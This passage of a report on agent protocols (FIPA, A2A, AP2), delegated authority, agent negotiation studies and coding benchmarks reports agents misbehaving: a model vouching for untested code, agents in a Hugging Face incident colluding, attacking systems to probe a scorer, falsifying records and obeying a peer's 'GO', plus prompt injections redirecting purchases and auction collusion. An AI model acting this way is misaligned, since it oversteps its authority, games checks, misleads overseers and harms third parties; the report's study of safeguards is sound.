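Smith could be relaxed about this because his computers all worked on the same problem, so a sensor computer had nothing to gain by claiming a sensor it didn't have. An outside firm that wants the company's business may well exaggerate in its bid, and a binding proposal doesn't make the firm any better at sales tax. But Smith's announcement lets the manager decide what a bid must contain, so A could require every bidder to return its totals for ten sample invoices whose correct totals A already knows. Those results would be better evidence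 of skill than an Agent Card, which is the same for every customer.

### Why the web passed them by

These languages had little success on the web. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to their rigidity, their poor fit with web service interfaces, and the work of building and maintaining ontologies, the formal vocabularies that agents must share. FIPA's example of a plum sale uses one called "fruit-market". For the invoicing repair, somebody would have to define terms such as "discount" and "taxable price", persuade both firms to adopt the definitions, and update them whenever the tax rules changed. FIPA itself required little common ground, since compliant agents had to implement only one of its 22 acts, "not understood".

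Developers could use FIPA's messages and ignore what they were supposed to mean. JADE, a widely used platform for building FIPA agents, did not explicitly take their meaning into account, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*. The add-on could stop an agent from sending an "inform" message whose content was an action instead of a statement, but the agent could still send a statement it believed to be false.

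The fixed list of acts also caused trouble. Chopra and Singh observe that a single broad meaning rarely suited a particular application, so developers added their own undocumented meanings. They recommend that each application define its own acts in terms of commitments. Labrou, Finin and Peng complain that the debate over semantics had crowded out practical issues that needed solving before anyone could build robust agent systems. Their complaint seems fair, given how little of the semantics reached working software.

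Language models remove much of the vocabulary problem. B can read "compute tax on the discounted price" and act on it without a shared ontology, and A can explain an unusual discount in a sentence. But a shared ontology had the advantage that a FIPA agent could reply "not understood" to an unfamiliar term, and the exchange stopped until someone fixed the problem. A language model tends to pick an interpretation and continue, so the same misunderstanding may go unnoticed until the invoices go out.

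Sincerity is no easier to observe in language models. When GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program it had never run in its final form, it broke FIPA's rule only if it didn't believe its own report. The record of its actions can't show whether it believed the report, and asking the model would only produce another one. Its written reasoning might offer clues, but a model may tailor that reasoning to whoever it expects to read it, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Even a reliable method of detecting beliefs inside a model would require access to the model, which B's operator isn't obliged to give.

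A language model may not have one definite belief to detect, either. FIPA's logic assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that the agent always knows what it believes and intends. But a language model can give opposite answers to the same question when it is worded differently, and it is hard to say which answer the model believes.

Commitments avoid this problem, and A can use them today without reviving FIPA-ACL. A can put the forty invoices, their correct totals and the deadline in the message that opens an A2A task, and ask B to accept those terms in writing before starting. A can then check whether B kept its promise by comparing B's results with the totals, whatever status B reports.

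## AP2: signed records of what a user authorized

B's promise to repair the software is of little use if the company can later deny that it authorized A to place the order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this problem for purchases by producing signed records of what a person allowed an agent to buy. The seller and the payment companies check those records before any money moves. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

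The launch version used three signed records, called mandates, for the buyer's intent, the final basket and the payment. Version 0.2 has two, one for the goods and one for the payment. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that this version came out on 28 April 2026. Its main addition covers purchases made while the user is away. Google gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. On the day of the release, Google also donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

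### A purchase while the user is away

Suppose the company's invoice printer breaks on a Friday and the office manager asks A to buy a replacement. A finds that the usual supplier has a sale starting on Saturday, when the manager is off. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how such a purchase works.

A first turns the request into limits by drafting two mandates, called "open" because they don't yet refer to a particular basket. The open checkout mandate allows A to buy one printer from this supplier, chosen from a list of three product numbers. The open payment mandate allows A to spend up to $200 from the company's card before Monday. A also has to repeat back to the manager what it thinks it should buy.

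The manager sees the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must be controlled by a conventional program and not a language model, and approves them with a fingerprint. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It therefore treats every agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker and requires all later checks to run in conventional code.

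The fingerprint triggers a digital signature on the manager's phone. As with Agent Cards, the signature exposes any later change but doesn't show whose key made it. A verifiable credential, which is a set of claims signed by an issuer, connects the key to a person or an account, provided the party checking it trusts the issuer. The company's bank could issue one to the manager's phone, stating that the holder of this key may use this card. A supplier that trusts the bank can then accept a mandate from a manager it has never dealt with.

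The format also lets A show each party only what that party needs. Some entries in the mandate appear as hashes, short values that are easy to compute from the contents but practically impossible to reverse, and A reveals the contents where necessary. The supplier learns that the printer it is selling is on the list, but not which other printers A would have accepted.

Each open mandate contains A's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without A's private key. The manager no longer needs to be present.

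On Saturday one of the three printers drops to $189. A assembles a basket, and the supplier signs it, fixing the product, the price and the terms of sale. A then signs two "closed" mandates with its own key, one accepting the basket and one authorizing the payment. Both contain the hash of the signed basket, so nobody can use the payment for a different order. Each also contains a hash linking it to the open mandate it relies on.

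A sends the payment mandates to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks them against the manager's limits and returns a payment token for this purchase. A passes the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier. The supplier checks the basket against the list, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket before charging the card. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt.

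AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. In its sample transaction, where the agent buys gold sneakers for $199 under a $200 limit, the mandates expire after one hour. A's mandates have to last all weekend, which leaves more time for something to go wrong, such as A trying to buy two printers under the same mandate. AP2 forbids the second purchase unless A has a receipt showing that the first one failed, and it requires A's software to protect these receipts from A's language model. The payment companies may also reject duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

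### What the records prove in a dispute

If the company contests the charge on Monday, the parties can produce seven records:

| Record | Who signs it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The manager, or the firm that provides A | Which products and sellers the manager approved |
| Open payment mandate | The manager, or the firm that provides A | Which spending limits the manager approved |
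| Basket | The supplier | What the supplier offered, at what price and on what terms |
| Closed checkout mandate | A | That A accepted this basket |
| Closed payment mandate | A | That A authorized this amount, to this seller, for this basket |
| Checkout receipt | The supplier | That the supplier accepted or rejected the order |
| Payment receipt | The payment processor | That the payment succeeded or failed |

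An investigator recomputes the basket's hash, confirms that both closed mandates contain it, repeats the checks against the limits and matches each receipt to its mandate. If everything agrees, the AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, treats the records as evidence of what each party saw, but leaves others, such as the card network, to decide who should pay.

These records would settle many ordinary disputes. If the supplier charged $289 for a $189 printer, its own signature on the basket would prove the overcharge. If A had ordered a television, the supplier should have refused, because no television was on the list.

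The first two rows of the table call for some caution, because AP2 lets the firm that provides the agent sign the open mandates in place of the user if the seller and the payment companies trust that firm. The sample mandates in the documentation are signed this way. A record signed by the firm proves that the firm vouches for the manager's approval, which is weaker evidence if the firm is a party to the dispute.

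The mandates also have no standard field for the manager's original request. An investigator can compare the basket with the limits, but would need another record to check whether A set limits that matched the request.

### The wrong printer

The new printer arrives on Monday, and it connects only by USB cable. The company's invoicing software runs on a server in another building and can print only over the network. The old printer was a network printer, so a colleague who had looked at it would have known what to buy.

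A had put the USB model on its list because it was a cheap laser printer from the right supplier. Each entry on an AP2 list consists of a product number and a title. The manager saw "Laser printer, black and white" and approved it.

Every signature is valid, the product number is on the list, the price is under the limit, the hashes match, and both receipts show success. In a dispute, these records would help the supplier, which sold exactly what the manager had approved. They prove that A had authority to buy the printer and that the purchase conformed to the mandates, but the mandates didn't express what the manager wanted.

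AP2's security notes acknowledge the problem. They consider an agent that picks a bad product after a prompt injection, and claim only that the limits will cap the damage, here at $200. That claim is fair, and the cap is useful. But the list of frequently asked questions goes too far when it says that signed proof of the user's intent addresses the risk of an agent "hallucinating" and making an incorrect purchase. Here the mistake was in A's list, and the manager's signature proved only that the manager had approved that list.

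### Why no list of limits is complete

The manager could have added "must connect to the network", but the next printer might be too wide for the shelf or need a cartridge that nobody sells locally. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what should happen in every possible situation. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing down all that they can foresee would cost more than it saves. Some terms, such as "a printer that suits our office", are also useless in a dispute because an outsider couldn't verify them.

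Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply this argument to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). They compare the goal that designers give an AI system to a contract, and argue that the goal will be incomplete for similar reasons. In one of their examples, a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot has no reason to go around it. A human worker would go around the vase even though the employment contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker knows what employers generally want and a court would read a duty of reasonable care into the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some equivalent of these shared norms and institutions to fill the gaps.

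The economist Oliver Hart asked who has the right to decide when a contract doesn't cover a situation. In AP2, it is usually the agent. The checks establish only that a purchase satisfies the limits, so A may choose any purchase that does, including the USB printer, which the manager would not be happy with.

In one of AP2's own examples, a user asks for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The protocol has a standard limit for price but none for distance to the stage. It also has none for product category, so A can't write "any network laser printer" and has to list product numbers instead. If A leaves out the list, the remaining limits allow anything the supplier sells for up to $200.

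### Questions, tighter limits and approvals

A could ask the manager a question before drafting the limits. Asking "Does the printer need to connect to the network?" would have taken a few seconds and prevented the mistake. But A has to realize that the connection matters, and a model that overlooked it when drafting the limits may also overlook it when choosing questions. A could ask twenty questions to be safe, but answering them might take the manager as much effort as buying the printer without A's help.

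Tighter limits make L smaller, but a limit that excludes bad purchases may exclude some good ones too. If the mandate names a single printer that the manager knows will work, A can't buy the wrong one. However, if that model sells out on Saturday morning, A can't buy anything, even if the supplier has an equally good printer for $10 less.

Developers can add new kinds of limits to AP2, such as a required connection type, if they define exactly how to check them. AP2 requires any software that doesn't support a limit to treat it as failed. This is the safe choice, but an unusual limit would block the purchase at most shops until many sellers supported it.

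The third remedy is to have the manager approve the final basket. AP2 supports this even after the manager has left. A supplier that can't tell whether a basket meets the limits can return an error that brings the manager back to confirm the purchase. The documentation suggests this for requests that don't name a specific product. Waiting for the manager delays the purchase, and the agent may miss out on limited-run tickets as a result.

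Approval also works only if the person looks carefully. The manager had approved the USB printer once from its title, and might well do so again. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests stop examining them, and propose letting routine, low-risk steps pass while demanding more thought, such as a written justification, when the stakes or uncertainty are high.

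How much of this is worthwhile depends on whether the company can undo the purchase. The sample basket in AP2's documentation includes a 30-day right of return. With similar terms, a company that received the wrong printer would have to mail it back and go a few days without invoices, so one or two sensible questions would be enough. A non-refundable $20,000 purchase justifies a short list and having a person read the final basket.

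### Narrowing authority along a chain

The printer purchase involves only one agent. In the invoicing repair, authority passes from the company to A, B and C, and it should shrink at each step. The company might allow A to read and change all of its invoicing code. A needs to give B access only to one copy of that code. B needs to let C run the copy on sample invoices, but not change it. If P stands for each agent's permissions, the rule is

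P(C) ⊂ P(B) ⊂ P(A).

Tomašev and colleagues call this privilege attenuation. An attacker who takes over C can then disrupt the tests but can't alter the code or read customer records. They also suggest controlling which permissions an agent may pass on, since B may be good at repairing tax software but bad at judging whether C is trustworthy.

An ordinary password can't enforce any of this, because if B gives C its password, C can do everything B can. MCP doesn't help much either, because it gives callers full use of a tool and has no built-in way to restrict them to reading, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. They propose access tokens based on an existing design called Macaroons. A could create a token that works only for one folder, and B could add "read only" before passing it to C. Anyone who holds the token can add restrictions, but a chain of hashes stops them from removing earlier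 ones.

Narrow permissions require B to predict what C will need. If B grants too few, C has to stop and ask for more. This may happen often in a long chain, but stopping is sometimes the right outcome. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding fixed points to chains where nobody can tell who is responsible any more. At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

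AP2 version 0.2 doesn't yet cover delegation chains, though its specification says that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another. So if B needed $50 of the company's money to rent test computers, A would have no standard way to give it a smaller mandate. But the checking rules would suit such a chain well, because whoever checks a series of mandates has to apply the limits in every open mandate. A later mandate could therefore add limits but not remove any.

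### Who is the agent?

Narrow permissions also depend on knowing which agent is using them, which AP2 largely does not address. It aims to limit what agents can do without having to trust them. Sellers that want to deal only with known agents must arrange that outside the protocol.

The FIDO Alliance has a working group on how users can securely delegate actions to agents and how others can tell a user's action from an agent's. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. A second group, led by members from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard.

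The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has finished some of the parts. AP2 uses the IETF's published format for credentials that reveal only selected entries. An IETF standard from 2020 lets a login token name a person, the program acting for them, and earlier programs in the chain. Services must base their decisions only on the person and the current program, so the earlier names serve only as a record. AP2's method of linking one mandate to the next is less settled. It comes from a 2026 document by G. Oliver that AP2 lists as an "individual draft", meaning one author's proposal that still has to find wider agreement.

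The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software agents in February 2026. The paper invited comments on a possible demonstration project and set no requirements.

Better identity standards would have helped when B gave C access to the live customer records, because the company could have seen that an unknown agent was using them. Those standards would have made no difference to the printer purchase, since everyone knew which agent had made it.

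### Payment before anyone has checked the work

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google's own AI laboratory, consider AP2 useful for delegated work because a mandate caps what the principal can lose if the worker agent fails. But they criticize the protocol for having no way to verify the quality of the work or make payment depend on it, for instance by releasing the money in stages. It also has no procedure for taking money back, so the parties have to go to arbitration outside the protocol.

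Suppose A uses AP2 to pay B's firm $500 for the invoicing repair. The firm signs a basket containing one software repair, A signs the mandates, and the processor charges the card. AP2 checks the amount, the payee and the product number. Both receipts can show success before B has changed any code, and they would show the same if the software still charged tax on the full price after the repair.

The criticism was made of the 2025 launch version and still applies to version 0.2. The new version explains in detail how to check a purchase made in the user's absence, but it still has no record of whether the goods arrived or the work was satisfactory, and no conditional payment. Procedures for resolving disputes are also still outside its scope.

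AP2's stated aim is to provide evidence for payment networks, which already have their own dispute rules. A cardholder can ask the card network to reverse a charge when goods never arrive or don't match their description, and the signed basket would help decide such a claim. This works better for buying a printer than for paying for a software repair, because a card network is poorly placed to judge whether software calculates sales tax correctly. AP2 also supports payments in digital currencies, which are generally much harder to reverse.

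A can make the payment conditional without any change to AP2 by signing the closed payment mandate only after the repaired code has passed the test on the forty invoices. But B's firm would then have to hand over the code first, and A could keep it and never sign. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the tests are finished, would protect both sides, but they would have to set it up outside AP2.

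## Whose goals agents pursue when they negotiate and work together

Before A and B's firm can use escrow, they have to agree on it, along with a price and a delivery date. A2A can carry their offers, and signatures can prove who accepted what. But the company also needs A to look after its interests, and A can agree to a bad deal even when every message arrives.

Three different things can go wrong:

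- **A serves the company badly.** It accepts a poor deal that nobody pushed it into, because it missed a better one.
- **A yields to the other side.** B's bargaining, pressure or trickery gets A to accept terms that suit B's firm.
- **The agents settle on an aim that no principal set.** For example, A, B and C all work to make the tests pass, while the company wants correct invoices and the firm wants a satisfied customer.

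### A fair-looking deal that costs both sides

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested whether agents find the best deal available. They wrote negotiation rules that fit inside A2A's task messages, with an MCP tool for sending each offer. In their bargaining game, two agents divide two goods, 100 units of each. One agent gets 2 points for every unit of the first good and 1 point for every unit of the second. The other agent has the reverse values, and neither can see the other's.

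In the invoicing example, the two goods could be an early delivery date and a favourable price. Suppose 100 small steps separate the date the firm would like from the date the company would like, and another 100 separate their preferred prices. The company urgently needs to send its invoices, so each step toward an early date is worth 2 points to it and each step toward a low price is worth 1. The firm has staff free but needs the money, so its values are the other way round. If A and B meet in the middle on both, the result is

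company: 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150

firm: 50 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 150

for a total of 300. If the company gets its date and the firm gets its price, the result is

company: 100 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 200

firm: 0 × 1 + 100 × 2 = 200

for a total of 400, the most the game allows. Both principals are 50 points better off than if their agents had split everything evenly. The agents could get there gradually, because each time the company gives up a step on price for a step on the date, both sides gain a point.

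Albayaydh and Zhao measure a deal's efficiency as its total divided by the best possible total, so the even split scores 75%. They compared three ways of negotiating. The first was free conversation. In the second, the structured version, agents could send only fixed types of message, such as an offer or an acceptance. The third added a runtime check, a program that reads each message before the other agent receives it. If a message breaks a rule, for example by changing the deadline or claiming more than 100% of a good, the program returns it to the sender with an error. They ran 30 trials of each combination, and both agents in a trial ran on the same small model from Meta.

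| Model | Way of negotiating | Trials with a deal | Average efficiency of deals | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured, with check | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Structured | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
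| Llama 4 Scout | Structured, with check | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The agents had little trouble reaching a deal. When Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations that Llama 3.1 had supposedly failed, they found that two contained an agreement their scoring program had missed. In the third, an agent had written "ACCEPT" under its own counteroffer.

The models had trouble reaching good deals. In free conversation, both averaged close to what an even split would give, about 75% of the best total. That figure is only a rough reference point because the study varied the values between trials. The structured messages helped Scout but made almost no difference to Llama 3.1's average. Adding the check reduced Llama 3.1's shortfall, measured against the best total, from 24.2 to 21.8 percentage points, but with 30 trials this could easily be chance. Scout's shortfall grew slightly, from 16.5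 to 17.2 points. The check mainly made the results more consistent, especially for Llama 3.1.

The program could hardly have done more, because meeting in the middle breaks no rule. To detect the missed trade, it would need information about what each principal values, and A has good reason to keep that from B. If B knew how urgently the company needed the repair, it could charge more for an early date. Albayaydh and Zhao also told their agents to keep their values private, so part of the shortfall may have come from withholding that information. In free conversation, the instructions also asked only for a division that both agents found acceptable, and an even split meets that requirement. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that models trained to be agreeable may concede too early, but they did not test this.

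Efficiency is also limited because it measures how much value the agents found together, but not whether one of them gave away its principal's share. If A gave the firm everything it wanted on both date and price, the firm would get 300 points and the company none, but the deal would still score 75%.

In a second experiment, three agents took part in a sealed-bid auction for an item that each valued differently, for example at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Because an agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, its best bid is what the item is worth to its principal. In all 30 trials with each model, the item went to the agent that valued it most. The winning agent bid its exact value in every trial with Scout but in only one with Llama 3.1, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

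The two models did equally well on outcome alone, since bids of 75 and 100 both beat 65. But bidding 100 for something worth 90 is a risk the principal didn't ask for. If a rival had bid 95, the principal would have paid 95 and lost 5.

These were small models bargaining against copies of themselves, and the results say little about what the best models of 2026 would achieve.

### Taking the first offer

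*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which Microsoft Research presented in November 2025, simulates a market in which agents handle the whole purchase. The customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version has 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors.

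The researchers score each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where V is what a satisfied customer would get out of the order, set at twice the average price of the items, and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses even one. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and the plate costs $11 on average, so V is $22. A restaurant that has everything and charges $12 gives the customer $22 − $12 = $10. One that charges $9 but has no music gives 0 − $9 = −$9. Each customer's agent has instructions to find a business that meets all the requirements at the lowest price.

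When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for customers. The agents did worse when they had to search for businesses themselves, although most of the commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right items.

Customers did worse when there were more businesses to choose from. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its customers were no better off.

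The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, doing so in 60% to 100% of cases depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at ten to thirty times, but their own figures show it can be smaller. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to make an offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. Even so, B's firm could win the repair just by replying a second sooner than a better and cheaper rival.

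These agents made poor choices for their customers without being manipulated. The problem was not limited to older or weaker models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models tested, accepted the first offer every time in some conditions.

### Yielding to the other side

Bansal and colleagues also gave some businesses dishonest descriptions. A restaurant might claim a fake award, invent reviews, warn of food poisoning at its competitors, or include a prompt injection telling agents to choose it regardless of the alternatives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, but the most forceful injection had some effect in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, injections often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

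An agent can also lose to an honest opponent that bargains better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 trial in which 69 of the company's employees traded their own belongings, each with a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Agents based on Claude then bargained in office chat channels for a week without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

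Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, and deals counted in only one of them. In two of the other three, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

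People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of the difference came from their higher initial asking prices. Buyers who did this didn't pay significantly less than other buyers. So telling an agent to bargain hard did not make up for using a weaker model.

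The participants were volunteers with little to lose, trading with colleagues through agents made by their own employer. Strangers with more money at stake might try harder to exploit a weak agent.

In a case similar to the USB printer in the AP2 example, an employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent did not know he already had that snowboard and had no way to ask him during the week.

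### Aims that no principal set

Agents can also cooperate when their principals, or the people they deal with, need them not to. In the auction, suppose the agents with values of 90 and 65 agree beforehand that the one with 65 will stay out. The price then falls from 65 to 40, which serves both agents' principals, who can share the 25 saved at the seller's expense. Economists call this collusion, and Bansal and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models colluded.

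In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents worked together toward something nobody had asked for. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face that had nothing to do with their assigned tasks.

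Many of these agents had a task that was unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary under the same title that learning how the scorer worked was also the reason the agents gave most often in their written reasoning.

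OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) instead names the search for solutions online as a primary driver. But it also explains that most of the agents already had the answer to their task. They kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which fits METR's account better. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

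Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, because the group would learn from them. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments that no principal had requested, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this agent.

The agents generally understood that they had left their assigned task and that what they were doing was wrong. METR found that they joined in because they expected the group's research to be useful and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover doing so. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and ran the code. The second agent had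 no authority to approve this, just as C has no authority to tell B that it may use the live customer records, however confident C sounds.

Others refused. Some agents read the messages, recognized an attack and left, and a few even tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, which can mislead. The reasoning is better evidence than usual here, because the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. But the three investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR is probably right about the overall pattern, but the exact proportions are less certain.

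### What would keep an agent on its principal's side

**Training.** OpenAI is building exercises that teach its models to distrust instructions from agents without authority, to stay within their original task and to stop when a task is impossible. The exercises address the July incident, in which 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. But training was also part of the cause. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and it believes the habit began with training agents to work in teams. The company needs to teach its agents to cooperate and also to recognize when they shouldn't. It has not yet published results from the exercises.

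**Saying whom the agent serves.** A's instructions could name the company as its principal and state that messages from B are offers, not orders. Some evidence suggests that instructions matter. After the incident, OpenAI tested its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, and found that their tendency to break into infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. Because the test changed the instructions and software together, it doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

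Signatures could make such statements harder to ignore. If an agent accepted new authority only with its principal's signature, as AP2 requires for purchases, an unsigned "GO" from a peer would not authorize anything. A conventional program would have to enforce the rule, because the agents in July knew they were exceeding their limits and continued anyway.

However, telling an agent whom it serves doesn't make it good at the job. Every customer's agent in the Magentic market was told to get the customer the best deal, but most took the first offer.

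**Market rules.** A marketplace could collect offers until a deadline and then show them all to the customer's agent at once, much as a manager in Smith's Contract Net waits for bids before choosing. Firms would then gain nothing by answering faster, though every purchase would take longer. Bansal and colleagues did not test this rule, but they found that small changes to a market's procedures can noticeably change its results. The marketplace could also verify awards and reviews before letting businesses display them.

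This approach has limits. The second-price auction rewards honest bids from agents acting separately, but it can't stop two of them from agreeing in advance that one will stay out. Stricter rules also tend to close a market to newcomers. David Rothschild, one of the marketplace's designers, told Microsoft's news site that there is a tradeoff between tightly constrained agents, which are safer, and an open market, which he thinks is worth fighting for.

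**Separating agents.** Bidders that can't communicate before the deadline can't easily fix a price. Separation would also help with the invoicing repair. If A hired C directly, C would have less reason to please B, and B would have less chance to influence the test results. But A and B have to talk to each other, and C may need to ask B how to run the code, so complete isolation isn't practical for delegated work. Even isolated agents might make the same choices, as when three bidders that run on the same model all quote the same high price.

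When agents have to communicate, people can monitor their messages and reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not monitoring these tests. It also made this estimate in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring.

### Better models or better institutions

Some researchers expect better models to solve most of these problems. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their market to agents' mistakes rather than misaligned incentives, and much of the evidence supports them. The stronger models recognized crude tricks, Scout found better trades than the smaller Llama 3.1, and Opus completed about two more deals per person than Haiku. Developers also have a strong incentive to fix mistakes such as taking the first offer or missing a trade that would help both sides.

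The opposing view is that agents with conflicting principals need institutions, such as rules about conflicts of interest and someone to enforce them. Microsoft Research itself describes the marketplace's agents as having different information and competing incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument about incomplete contracts also supports this view, because the norms that fill the gaps in a human contract come largely from outside the two parties.

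Better models aren't enough when agents negotiate over price. Once A and B have found the best date for the repair, every further dollar the company saves is a dollar the firm loses, however intelligent their agents are. In Project Deal, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers $24.18 on average, while deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63. Giving the buyer a better agent appears to remove much of the seller's advantage. This helps the buyer at the seller's expense, which gives the seller a reason to look for an even better agent.

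A better model also makes B more useful to whoever B actually serves. If the outside firm instructs B to favour billing more hours, a more capable B will find more convincing reasons to bill them. The conflict could be even harder to see if one AI developer supplied both A and B. In Project Deal, Claude represented every buyer and seller, and this did no obvious harm among colleagues. But in a commercial market, the company would want to know whether the developer had any reason to favour the firm.

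The Hugging Face incident fits neither view neatly. All the agents worked for OpenAI, so there were no conflicting principals to regulate. The model behind most of the attack was highly capable and unusually persistent, and a weaker one would probably have given up sooner. More capability helps a principal only if the agent is still working on what the principal asked for.

For ordinary negotiations, the case for institutions seems stronger, mainly because the Project Deal employees with Haiku did not notice that their agent got worse deals, so they had no reason to complain or switch. Competition between agents only works if people can tell a good agent from a bad one. The owner of the folding bike could not have known from a single sale that another agent would have got $27 more. A marketplace could compare agents across thousands of sales and publish how each performs, but it would need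 a reason to do so, particularly if it sold one of the agents itself.

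## Coding tasks accepted on automated tests

To publish how well each coding agent performs, a marketplace would first need to know which of the agent's repairs worked. Software seems the easiest kind of work to check. A computer can run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers in seconds, whereas a person has to read and judge a business plan.

### How tests accept or reject a patch

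SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, builds its tasks from real bug fixes in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a bug report and the code from before the fix, and the model has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. Two sets of tests, which the model can't see, then check the patch. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second set passes both before and after the fix, so it catches patches that break something else. The model's patch has to pass every test in both sets.

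For the invoicing repair, suppose sales tax is 10% and a $100 item has a $20 discount. The faulty software charges $10 in tax instead of the correct $8, so a test that expects $8 belongs in the first set. A test that expects $10 on the same item without a discount belongs in the second.

These tests can reject a correct patch, for instance if they read the amount from a field called "tax_due" when that name isn't in the specification. They can also accept a wrong patch, such as one that fails only on untested invoices with two discounts. Rejecting a correct patch costs B's firm a payment it has earned, and B will probably complain. Accepting a wrong one costs the company's customers money, and it may be months before anyone notices.

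### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the faulty problems from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies adopted as a standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures.

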